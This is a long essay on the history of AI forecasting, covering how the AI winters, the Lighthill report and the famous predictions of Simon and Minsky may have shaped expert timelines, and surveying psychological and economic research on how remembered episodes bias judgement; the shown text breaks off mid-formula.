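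A little arithmetic shows how far this could move a public forecast. Suppose each year by which a forecast proves too early costs its author *a*, and each year by which it proves too late costs *b*. Let *p* be the author's private probability that AI will have arrived by the announced date. Moving the date one year later saves *a* if AI has not arrived by then and costs *b* if it has. The author does best where the two balance, so that *a*(1−*p*) = *bp*, which gives

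*p* = *a*/(*a*+*b*).

If the penalty for predicting AI too early equals the penalty for predicting it too late, a forecaster announces the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of arriving. If the penalty for being too early is four times as large, they announce the date by which they think the chance is 80%. Someone who privately gives AI a 50% chance within 20 years and an 80% chance within 60 would then say "60 years" in public. These penalties are invented, but the example shows that public forecasts could lengthen by decades without any change in what researchers believe.

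Surveys get closer to private opinion because respondents are unlikely to be quoted by name decades later. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. So even before the Lighthill report, and long before the expert-system bust, about three quarters expected it to take more than 20 years. Muehlhauser knew of no further survey until 2005. That gap of more than thirty years covers the whole period when researchers are supposed to have been hiding or losing their optimism, so there is no good way to tell which they were doing.

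### Advice to temper claims

Senior researchers have openly taught caution. Drew McDermott told the audience at a 1984 panel that they could prevent an AI winter "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". People still share the discussion. A blog post, *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), reprinted extracts because they matched the feelings of "many an AI researcher today". Toosi, Saboury and colleagues wrote *A Brief History of AI* (2022) to work out how to prevent another winter, and they blamed the first one partly on experts' exaggerations and false predictions.

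Wilson (2025) gives the most explicit advice in *NLP Meets the World*, a guide for natural language processing researchers who speak to journalists. One part is headed "Remembering AI Winters". Wilson argues that realistic expectations have modest downsides for the field, while a sudden collapse of public interest would do great harm. He admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees AI. He therefore suggests that researchers talk about successes people have stopped noticing, such as spam detection, early search engines and searchable copies of old texts, because doing so also helps them individually.

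Wilson asks for realistic expectations, not low ones, and a researcher who knew what was realistic could follow his advice without bias. This is harder for questions like the date of human-level AI, where a realistic answer is a wide range. Someone who has learned that overclaiming is by far the worse mistake will tend to pick the cautious end of that range. Wilson's comparison also leaves out the risk that, if expectations are too low, governments and the public might fail to prepare for something that researchers could see coming.

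It is hard to say how many researchers act on such advice. The heads of AI companies don't seem to share whatever restraint academics may feel. For example, one of Wilson's sources for grand expectations is an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on what AI could do for biology, economic development and peace.

### Dropping the name

Many people who worked on AI after the bust stopped calling it AI. Mitchell's advisers told her in 1990 to keep the term off her job applications, which was ordinary advice at the time. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that companies that had sold rule-based programs as expert systems sold the same basic idea in the 1990s as "business logic". Toosi and colleagues write that the second winter was so harsh that researchers turned to titles such as "informatics" and "analytics". But they work mostly in radiology and cancer research,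 and they describe the 1966 report on machine translation as aimed mostly at neural networks, so they are not the best source on what AI researchers were doing.

Haigh, in a more careful account of neural networks, gives two reasons why researchers until recently preferred labels such as "machine learning" to "AI". The winter had stigmatized the name, and supporters of symbolic AI, who programmed computers with explicit rules and facts, dominated the AI societies, so neural-network researchers felt more comfortable elsewhere. Neural-network researchers had held their own conference since 1987. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto his programme committee in 2011, few were interested, perhaps simply because they had no use for the older field by then.

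Some people avoided the term "artificial intelligence" before a winter could have been the reason. IBM's speech-recognition group did not think of its work as AI in the 1970s, although DARPA counted its own speech programme as AI. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that promoters during the boom often offered "expert systems" as a less controversial label than "artificial intelligence".

Not everyone avoided the term "AI" after the winters. The textbook that became standard around the world from 1995 had "Artificial Intelligence" as its main title. *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007), written after a visit to Google, described the company's business leaders as "waxing eloquent" about AI's glorious future. The incentive to avoid the term has since reversed. Bender (2026) argues that putting very different technologies under the name "AI" is now part of the marketing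 pitch.

Researchers who write "machine learning" on a grant application may do so only to get funding, so the change of name is little evidence of anyone's timeline. But it could have skewed forecasts by making AI's record look worse than it was. By the end of the 1990s people could dictate to a home computer, using statistical methods that IBM had developed outside AI. From 1996 banks could buy machines that read cheques with neural networks. A forecaster in 2005 who judged the field by products labelled as AI would have missed both. An outside-view forecast based on that record would have been too low, even if the forecaster had no fear of looking foolish.

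### The case of neural networks

The best example of experts learning the wrong lesson is a 1983 textbook's dismissal of neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. Its author, Elaine Rich, told students that nobody's attempts to build learning programs from random networks had "met with any degree of success", so she would not discuss the approach further. Her book became one of the two leading introductions to AI, and the other, by Patrick Winston, did not mention the approach at all. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in Nature a practical way to train networks with several layers. Hinton took the method to Microsoft for a summer project in 2009, and he and two students needed only months to match a speech system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

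Rich described the past accurately but was wrong about the future. Students who learned AI from either book would have had little reason to expect much of the approach that eventually worked, so they could easily have overestimated how long progress would take.

Still, the winter can't have caused her mistake, because she made it during the boom. Neural networks had lost favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind could recognize only a limited range of patterns. Leaving them out was also a reasonable choice in 1983, because the later methods needed far more computing power and data than researchers then had.

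The winter may even have helped, because, Haigh argues, the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for others. As a student at Manchester in the early 1990s, he learned mostly symbolic AI, but students who started a year later were taught neural networks in their regular second-year courses. He writes that neural networks, which computer scientists of the late 1970s saw as old and discredited, were new and exciting to those of the mid-1990s.

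### Whether the caution was a mistake

Researchers who declined to predict human-level AI in 1975 or 1985 turned out to be right, as decades passed without it. Their own work also gave them reasons for doubt. Muehlhauser quotes Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, who said researchers moved to specialized programs in the 1970s partly because building general ones was "very hard". It is difficult to call their caution excessive. The complaint that experts were too cautious is more plausible for the 2010s, when neural networks had begun to beat older methods. An expert who still reasoned from the failures of rule-based programs would have been using the wrong evidence.

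Money may also explain the lack of ambition. Schank told the 1984 panel that he was worried "not that expectations are too high, but that expectations are too low". He meant that researchers had forgotten they were there to do science and were nowhere near a solution. He blamed the boom rather than the memory of earlier failures. The boom had made it easier to join a start-up or do contract work than to run a university laboratory. If he was right, researchers stopped working on general intelligence partly because narrow programs paid so well.

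Most of the people who complained about timid colleagues also wanted those colleagues to work on something else. Schank wanted more basic research, and Brooks was promoting robots that learn by acting in the world. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) predicted a return to programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use specialized programs as tools. He also blamed the field's conservatism for its growing focus on "weak AI", meaning aids to human thought. None of these men measured how common the timidity was, though they knew the field well and may have been right. Nilsson was also able to make his case for general AI in the field's own magazine in the middle of the winter.

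The same doubt applies to the idea that experts dismissed early warnings about dangerous AI because they remembered the hype. In the 1990s, much of the discussion of human-level AI took place among futurists on mailing lists, and academics might have ignored them because they were outsiders. Some experts also thought the danger was remote before the first winter. In 1963, Shannon asked what people would do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over, but he judged from the machines of the day that the problem was a long way off, if it ever came.

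## The view that the winters are misremembered

Historians dispute much of the usual account of the first AI winter, though they broadly accept that a similar cycle followed with expert systems. In the usual account, AI's founders promised human-level machines within a few years, the Lighthill report discredited them in 1973, and funding and interest were scarce until about 1980. This account is mostly shared by people who cite the winters as a reason for caution and people who blame them for timidity.

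### A decade of growth

Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), an earlier column for Communications of the ACM, that AI grew steadily through the years usually given for the first winter, 1974 to 1980. Haigh cites the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978.

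SIGART's membership growth therefore sped up slightly, from about 19% a year before 1973 to about 23% a year afterwards. The ACM itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in 11 belonged to SIGART, and these figures imply that the share in 1969 was at most about one in 40.

Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of printed texts. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. They had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories describe as a golden age. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and researchers founded AAAI, the society that hosted the 1984 panel, in 1979.

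These figures measure only interest, but a winter also requires a sharp fall in funding. A field can gain members while its grants shrink, especially when the wider subject is growing quickly, as computer science was. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 ten years earlier, according to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM. Haigh calls his two sources a first step and gives no funding totals.

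The best evidence about funding is Nils Nilsson's judgement, which Muehlhauser quotes, that the promise of applications "sustained overall funding levels from both government and industry" in the 1970s. Nilsson also called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". He had no obvious reason to play down the cuts, since he worked at the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot project lost its military money. If he was right, AI as a whole had no winter in the 1970s on either count.

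### Whose money disappeared

Some laboratories did struggle in the 1970s. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. The agency funded people it knew, without competitive review or asking for specific results. In 1973 Congress, worried after Vietnam about military influence over universities, barred the agency from funding work with no direct military use. The agency added "Defense" to its name and attached more conditions to its grants.

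Most AI researchers had never had that kind of support, so they could not lose it. But those who had it were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, and Haigh thinks they turned their experience into the collective memory of the field. Six of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, or researchers whom Simon or his student Feigenbaum had trained.

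This explanation is plausible, but Haigh has not tested it by comparing memoirs from rich and poor laboratories. Insiders also disagree in their recollections. Nilsson remembered a boom, and Danny Hillis remembered MIT's laboratory growing explosively in 1974, a year after the supposed collapse began.

The term "AI Winter" must have been applied to the 1970s later, because when Drew McDermott used it in 1984, he meant something that might happen. Haigh blames online summaries more than scholarly histories for the two-winters story and singles out Wikipedia, which stated that there were "two major winters", in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Scholars repeat these dates too. *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (Shin, 2018), which was written to challenge the standard account, gives the same two periods when describing it, citing the historian Colin Garvey.

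However, the memory of disappointment is much older than Wikipedia. Patrick Winston was already talking about it in 1982, and so were several people on the 1984 panel. Online summaries may later have supplied the label and the tidy dates.

### What Lighthill was asked to do

The case for a 1970s AI winter is strongest for Britain. Its leading AI group was in Donald Michie's department at the University of Edinburgh. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the department was in trouble before Lighthill looked at it. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the administration, left in 1970. The others argued about who should take over his duties and competed for computer time, and the university considered splitting the department.

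Michie's group depended on the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh wanted it to buy an expensive American computer. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow who held a mathematics chair at Cambridge and had never worked on AI. He spent two months reading about AI and writing to researchers, and he warned readers that his report was a "highly personal view". The council published it in 1973 with four commentaries, in the volume now called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

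Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** This meant machines that replace people at particular jobs, such as reading typed characters, translating documents or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system.** Researchers here built models of the brain and mind and compared them with findings from biology and psychology.
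- **B, the bridge between them, which he also called building robots.** These machines and programs copied human skills, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job.

Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had clear aims and some respectable results. But an engineer automating a factory had more in common with other engineers than with someone modelling the visual cortex, so AI was a single field only if the work connecting the two areas was worthwhile. He doubted that it was, and he found the robot work the most discouraging part of the subject.

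Lighthill's main technical criticism was that researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine items grows far faster than the number of items. Ten objects can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty in more than two billion billion. A program that searches through combinations can therefore solve a toy problem and then fail completely on a slightly larger one. He observed that programs did well only when their authors had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the subject, which undermined the hope of a general method.

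He also thought it wise to check new predictions about AI against how earlier ones had turned out. Under the heading "Past disappointments", he wrote that most researchers admitted to having had high hopes in 1950 or 1960 that had come nowhere near being fulfilled. Yet in 1972 respected scientists were still telling him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. The report that supposedly caused the first winter was therefore an early case of using remembered failures to judge AI.

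### The replies

John McCarthy replied in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* that the three categories left out AI's own subject, which he saw as the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application and whether the solver is a person or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Anyone who recognizes only engineering and brain science will find that research on this question fits neither.

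McCarthy also objected to some of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system built with conventional engineering. McCarthy pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that a machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it would need AI. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work consisted of finding ways to reduce it.

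But he wrote that although Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", this did not prove that everything in AI was all right. He complained that researchers would make a computer do something new and publish the result without explaining how the program worked. Some had predicted what computers would achieve by certain dates using general problem-solving schemes they had designed, and he asked for more cautious hopes in future. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far.

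British researchers were divided. Michie defended his laboratory and asked for better computers. The computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in Michie's department, also largely agreed, because he valued AI mainly as a way to understand the human mind. He left for Sussex the following year.

### The steer from the council

Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's and Michie's papers to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Agar also traces the criticism of category B to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Research on robots that did no useful work was bound to do badly by that standard. Michie had once drawn a very similar map of the field for the same council, showing two large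 areas joined by a bridge marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme from it, directly or indirectly.

Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The summary of Agar's paper supports the claim that the council steered the report but does not describe a plan to close anything. Either way, a forecaster should not treat the report as an impartial assessment of AI, because a funder worried about costs chose the author and influenced what he looked for.

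His criticisms could still be right. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, went through them one by one and concluded that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. In 1990 no commercial system could transcribe continuous speech, and computers still could not read most handwriting. Machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected, though mostly with conventional programming. Lighthill also did not foresee that computer scientists would put artificial neural networks to practical use.

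Lam's tally would look worse for Lighthill today, since machines now do all of these things. His judgement was sound for 17 years but turned out badly over 50, so whether he counts as a good forecaster depends on when one checks.

### How far the damage spread

In Britain the damage was considerable. An introduction to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* says that the academic establishment, including the funding body, had a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade. Bushell calls the impact "seismic" and writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly.

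Lam, a former civil servant, tried to explain why Lighthill's short report had so much influence. He had sat on a jury and a government research board in the same period, and noticed that the members of both began without firm opinions and were grateful when somebody expressed a strong one. He thought the report had the same effect on officials who did not know what to make of AI, especially the great majority who had never read it. They knew only that it was unfavourable, although Lighthill had approved of much of the work in two of his three categories.

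Research continued even in Edinburgh. Geoffrey Hinton started his doctorate there in 1972, while Lighthill was preparing his report. Ten years later Lighthill, who was hardly a neutral witness, claimed in a letter found by Agar that his intervention had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by sidelining Michie.

There is little evidence for the usual claim that the report also prompted cuts abroad, and Haigh considers it unclear whether it did. The American restrictions of 1973 had a separate cause in the politics of the Vietnam War, and Washington had stopped paying for machine translation seven years earlier. American researchers did notice the report. Nilsson and ten others wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and McCarthy debated Lighthill on BBC television that summer, but this shows only that researchers were concerned. A document in which an American official gave the report as the reason for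 a cut would be much better evidence, and Haigh does not cite one.

### What Simon and Minsky predicted

In the familiar story, the founders also made absurd promises. The most quoted example is Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser checked the original passage and found that Simon still expected people to have jobs in 1980, because of the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but drives a bulldozer only twice as fast. If machines are expensive, a company does best to use them for the accounts and leave the bulldozers to people, even though machines are faster at both. Simon thought people would keep rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

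Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level AI, but it is a weak reason. Comparative advantage can leave people in jobs that machines could do, so the context softens Simon's forecast about employment but not his forecast about technology. Haigh quotes other passages from the same year that are just as bold. Simon wrote that it would be technically possible in "much less than 25 years" to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving ability within a decade. He also thought a larger share of workers would be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives elephants) and a smaller share would be scientists and executives.

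The case for correcting the record is much stronger for Marvin Minsky. In November 1970 Life magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach reported that other researchers thought 15 years was more realistic.

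Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. In a 1997 book he still said Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article contained imaginary quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. Muehlhauser found plain mistakes in it. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

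A forecaster should leave that quotation out of the record, but Minsky's own writing was still optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In the 1997 book he remembered being a realist who thought an intelligent system might take four to 400 years. Muehlhauser found no sign that Minsky gave that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

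### What other researchers expected

The 1972 survey is better evidence of what the field believed than quotable forecasts from two people, Simon and Minsky. About three quarters of its respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives the median answer as 50 years and notes that the collection of forecasts Muehlhauser examined has only 11 others from before 1980. People remember those forecasters, although the survey's respondents outnumber them by more than five to one.

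Other experts of the time also wrote soberly. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a study based on AI researchers' opinions, took it as given that machines were "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

The survey has weaknesses. Michie published it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), which appeared in Nature within weeks of the Lighthill report, and he had good reason to present his colleagues as sensible. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that he explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Respondents apparently had only five dates to choose from, so someone whose own estimate was 35 years may have chosen 50.

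Some of the caution of 1972 may also have been insincere. In June of that year, ten men from AI research and related industries, including Michie, met on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of machines as intelligent as people. They decided it was too early to speculate about how their work would affect society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. This suspicion applies less to a poll that reported only totals, since no respondent had to defend a predicted date in public.

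In the survey, 59% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2022 at the latest, but no system that year could match an adult's full range of abilities. Ordinary researchers were also too optimistic, but by much less than the famous quotations suggest.

### The winter that did happen, and where it did not

None of this rescues the late 1980s. Haigh, who denies the first winter, describes the second as a slump of two decades.

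Vassilis Galanos, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* that the term "AI winter" falsely suggests that nothing was happening, when much of the work carried on under other names. A 1989 proposal to extend DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, for instance, replaced the goal of "machine intelligence" with "software". That is a fair point about research, but people rarely drop a name that helps them raise money, so the renaming is also evidence that AI's reputation had collapsed.

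The collapse was not worldwide, since AI in South Korea grew throughout it with money from government and industry. Shin connects this growth to the difficulty of using computers without knowing English, at a time when the country was moving towards democracy and many Koreans wanted technology that served ordinary citizens. Researchers tried to build machines that could read handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet. This was difficult because Hangul combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into blocks that often look alike. Some researchers turned to neural networks because people read the blocks so easily. In 1994 South Korea hosted an international conference on neural information processing with 300 papers from 20 countries.

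Shin's figures probably overstate the boom. They count Korean books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence", and some of those must have been about medicine. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, an article in AI Magazine, also cautions that AI there "was not always flourishing". Still, South Korea had no bust comparable to the American one.

The Korean researchers did remember failure. Several had studied in the United States and returned in 1985 to found Korea's first AI association. According to Shin's *Learning from AI Winter* (2018), they had seen American enthusiasm for AI turn into "sarcastic disillusionment" in the late 1970s. Their chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, warned in the association's newsletter in 1986 that the press was exaggerating AI's successes. He wrote that he had watched many projects fail because people expected too much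 from immature technology. The association also gave public lectures against hype. This is a problem for Haigh's account, because these researchers did not belong to the few pampered laboratories with their own story to defend. Kim had taken his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then worked for an aerospace company's research centre. Disappointment in the 1970s seems to have spread beyond the laboratories that lost easy money.

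### How the corrections affect the other two views

If the winters are misremembered, the argument for keeping forecasts low loses some of its best anecdotes but is only slightly weaker. Someone who counts booms would have one failed boom instead of two, and Laplace's rule would raise the chance that the present boom produces AGI from one in four to one in three. This mainly confirms that such a count is weak evidence.

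Counting years gives a different result, because a year of steady research is a better test of AI than a year without money. If the seven years from 1974 to 1980 were ordinary working years, they count as full years of failure rather than half-years. For the optimist in the earlier calculation, who started with a one in 20 chance of success in the first year, this change lowers the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 10.5% to 10.1%. The correction favours the pessimists, but it is too small to matter.

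How far one discounts expert forecasts because of famous past predictions depends heavily on who is quoted. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and 66 years have passed. Someone who took him as typical would multiply the time experts forecast by at least 3.3. The median respondent of 1972 said 50 years, and 54 have passed, which gives a factor of at least 1.1. Both factors will keep growing until human-level AI arrives, and neither should be used as a formula.

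The dates are a problem for the claim that the winters made experts too cautious. Most respondents to the 1972 survey were cautious before Lighthill's report came out and before Congress limited military funding, so a winter did not cause their caution.

A narrower version of the claim could still be true. The bold public forecasts had come from a few people at the top laboratories, and those laboratories did lose money in the 1970s. If Simon, Minsky and their colleagues stopped naming dates because of that, published forecasts would have become scarce even though most researchers had neither suffered nor changed their minds. Published forecasts were scarce after 1973, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

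A story can also influence forecasts without being true. A researcher who adds ten years to a forecast because they have read that AI collapsed twice is reacting partly to something that did not happen. The Korean researchers believed a version of the story and lectured the public about it, yet they then took on a hard problem with a method that the leading American textbooks had dismissed or left out. Their memory of failure made them careful about what they promised, but it does not seem to have made them less ambitious.

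## How recalled episodes distort judgement in other fields

The complaint that the AI winters left experts too cautious assumes that remembering a bad episode can shift the judgement of people who know their subject well. Psychologists and economists have tested this in other fields. Their main difficulty is that people who remember a crash also differ from everyone else in age, wealth and many other ways, so each study's design matters as much as its result.

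### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge something to be common or likely because examples of it come easily to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when examples are easy to recall for some other reason.

In a 1973 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with a given letter are easier to think of than words that have it third, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median guess for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In a variant of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no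 difference.

In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Listeners who tried to write the names down recalled about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the others. Of 99 other listeners asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. People may remember technologies in the same lopsided way, recalling the famous failure of expert systems more easily than the success of relational databases, which became too ordinary to notice.

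Tversky and Kahneman could check the answers in all ten of the paper's experiments by counting, but they said they were speculating when they turned to one-off events. They imagined a clinician judging whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician recalls past patients who did, notices that nearly all were severely depressed, and concludes that this patient is in danger. But most depressed patients never attempt suicide, and the clinician needs to know what share of them do. A forecaster makes the same mistake by listing failed technologies, noticing that they were all overhyped, and concluding that an overhyped technology is likely to fail. The forecaster needs to know what share of overhyped technologies failed.

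They also quoted a 1962 study of people who managed land on flood plains, which described them as "prisoners of their experience". The managers seemed to prepare for floods no larger than those they had recently seen. An AI researcher who had known only slow progress might likewise fail to imagine fast progress, even if they were not afraid of looking foolish.

### Resemblances that should not count

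The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant reminders of the past can sway people's decisions. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary college players. They rated players higher when the description compared them with a current professional in the same position.

In one experiment, 42 political science students read about an imaginary international crisis and recommended how to resolve it. Different versions of the crisis resembled different historical events in irrelevant ways, and the students' recommendations varied with the event their version resembled.

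Gilovich chose the resemblances himself and made them irrelevant, so the raters and students had no good reason to respond to them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that resemblances influence judgement than any collection of speeches in which politicians mention the past, because people also cite history to defend decisions they have already made. But the groups were small, and their answers had no consequences. The football results also show that a comparison can make people too hopeful. An irrelevant likeness to the early internet could therefore inflate a forecast of AI, just as one to expert systems could depress it.

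### People who lived through bad markets

Economists use the term "experience effect" for a lasting change in beliefs or risk-taking caused by living through an event. The best-known evidence comes from Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2011), named after people who supposedly avoided shares for life because they remembered the 1930s.

Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households' finances going back to 1964. For each household, they calculated a weighted average of the stock market's inflation-adjusted returns in every year since the head of the household was born. They estimated from the data how much weight recent and distant years should get. They then checked whether people with a lower average took fewer financial risks.

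*Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (Gorman, 2009) summarizes figures from an early version of a study of how the stock returns households have experienced relate to their investment in shares. Households at the 90th percentile of experienced returns were 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than those at the 10th, a large gap given that only 28.5% of the population owned shares on average. The households at the 90th percentile also put 5.7 percentage points more of their liquid assets into shares.

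Any fixed tendency of older people to avoid risk cannot explain this, because the gap in share ownership between generations moved with the gap in their experience, which changed direction over the period. In the 1960s, older people remembered the Depression, while younger people had mostly seen good years. By the early 1980s, younger people had known little but the poor markets of the 1970s, while older people had also seen better times. Comparing people within the same year also removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once.

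Wealth was the other obvious explanation, since a crash leaves shareholders poorer. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for wealth and income. They also found that people who had lived through poor stock returns avoided shares but not bonds, and that the reverse was true of people who had lived through poor bond returns. If they had simply felt poorer, we would expect them to avoid both.

The crash of 2008 shows roughly how large the effect is and how quickly it fades. American shares lost about 36% that year after inflation, 44 percentage points worse than their long-run average. For someone aged 30 in 2009, 2008 made up 6.7% of the weighted average, so it lowered their experienced return by about 3 points. By the study's estimates, this would reduce share ownership at that age by about 6 points, from roughly 20%. The effect on a 60-year-old would be half as large. For the younger person, the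 weight of 2008 falls to 3.8% after ten years and 1.7% after thirty.

People may avoid shares because they dislike risk, even if they don't expect low returns. However, the 2011 version also found that people who had lived through poor returns were more pessimistic about future returns. That is closer to a forecasting bias, because the old and the young face the same market, so if they expect different returns, at least one group must be wrong.

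The effect does not seem universal. In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that the economic growth people had lived through predicted share ownership among Germans raised in the West but not among those raised in the communist East. Both groups lived through the same economy after reunification, so what people take from an episode may depend on their earlier experience.

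Personal experience also distorts experts' judgement. Malmendier (2021), in *Experience Effects in Finance*, a review of this research, reports that members of the committee that sets American interest rates skew their inflation forecasts towards the inflation they have lived through, even though they have all the historical data and a large staff to analyse it. She concludes that knowledge from other sources does not undo the effects of experience. If so, reading about an AI winter would influence a researcher less than losing a grant in one.

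### Chief executives after 2008

The closest parallel to the claim about AI experts is a study of professionals forecasting in their own field. *Memory, Retrieved Context, and Bias in Management Earnings Forecasts* (Koo, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines 3,678 annual profit forecasts that 466 American chief executives issued for their own companies between 2002 and 2018. Koo, Wang and Wu treated the 2008 financial crisis as an event that would bring earlier recessions to mind.

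If memories of earlier recessions distorted judgement, chief executives who had led companies through them should have changed their forecasts more than those who had not. They became more pessimistic after 2008, and so did those who had seen high local unemployment during the crisis. The extra pessimism took about three years to disappear, mainly among those with more experience of recessions.

Every chief executive went through the crisis, so the crisis alone cannot explain why some became more pessimistic than others. Looking at changes in each group also removes existing differences, such as a habit of forecasting low. The design is still weaker than an experiment, because nobody can observe what a chief executive remembers. Those who had been through an earlier recession may have known how slowly customers return. They may also have learned to promise little in bad times, because a company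 looks better when it beats its forecast.

The pessimism did not make the forecasts less accurate. A bias can change direction without the errors getting larger. If a company earns $100 million, a chief executive who used to forecast $102 million and now forecasts $98 million has gone from optimistic to pessimistic but is still off by $2 million. On this evidence, memory can make experienced people more pessimistic without making them worse forecasters.

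Koo and colleagues also found that executives with these memories issued fewer forecasts. This fits the suggestion that disappointment led AI researchers to stop naming dates. The effects were stronger among less able managers and in more complex firms, so the best forecasters in a field may be less affected than average ones.

Economists' forecasts also seem to draw on history. Goetzmann, Watanabe and Watanabe, in *Evidence on Retrieved Context*, studied the Livingston Survey, a long-running collection of economic forecasts. Past events that resembled current conditions helped explain the forecasts, even after the researchers accounted for recent trends. These precedents seemed to matter most for extreme forecasts. If the same is true of AI forecasts, precedents could influence the people who give the earliest or latest dates without moving a survey's median much.

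Memory can also make people too optimistic. In two experiments by Godker (2021), people who had chosen to invest in a risky stock remembered, a week later, 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than they had experienced. They remembered their choices as better than they were, much as Minsky seems to have remembered his forecasts. A researcher who staked a career on AI might therefore remember the winter as milder than it was, while a colleague in another department has no such reason to forget the losses.

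### Imagining a new risk from old ones

Human-level AI has no past record to consult, unlike shares and profits. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) propose that people judge the risk of new shocks, such as the arrival of AI, by recalling past experiences and using them to imagine the event. These experiences can come from quite different areas of life. In their account, an event seems more likely when it is easier to imagine.

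Similarity matters at both steps. People are more likely to recall an experience that resembles the event, and such an experience also makes the event easier to imagine. Call the similarity between a remembered experience *e* and the event S(*e*), on a scale from 0 to 1. Experiences compete for attention, so the chance of recalling *e* is S(*e*) divided by the total similarity of everything the person might recall. If σ(*e*) is the chance that *e* then lets the person imagine the event, the estimated probability is

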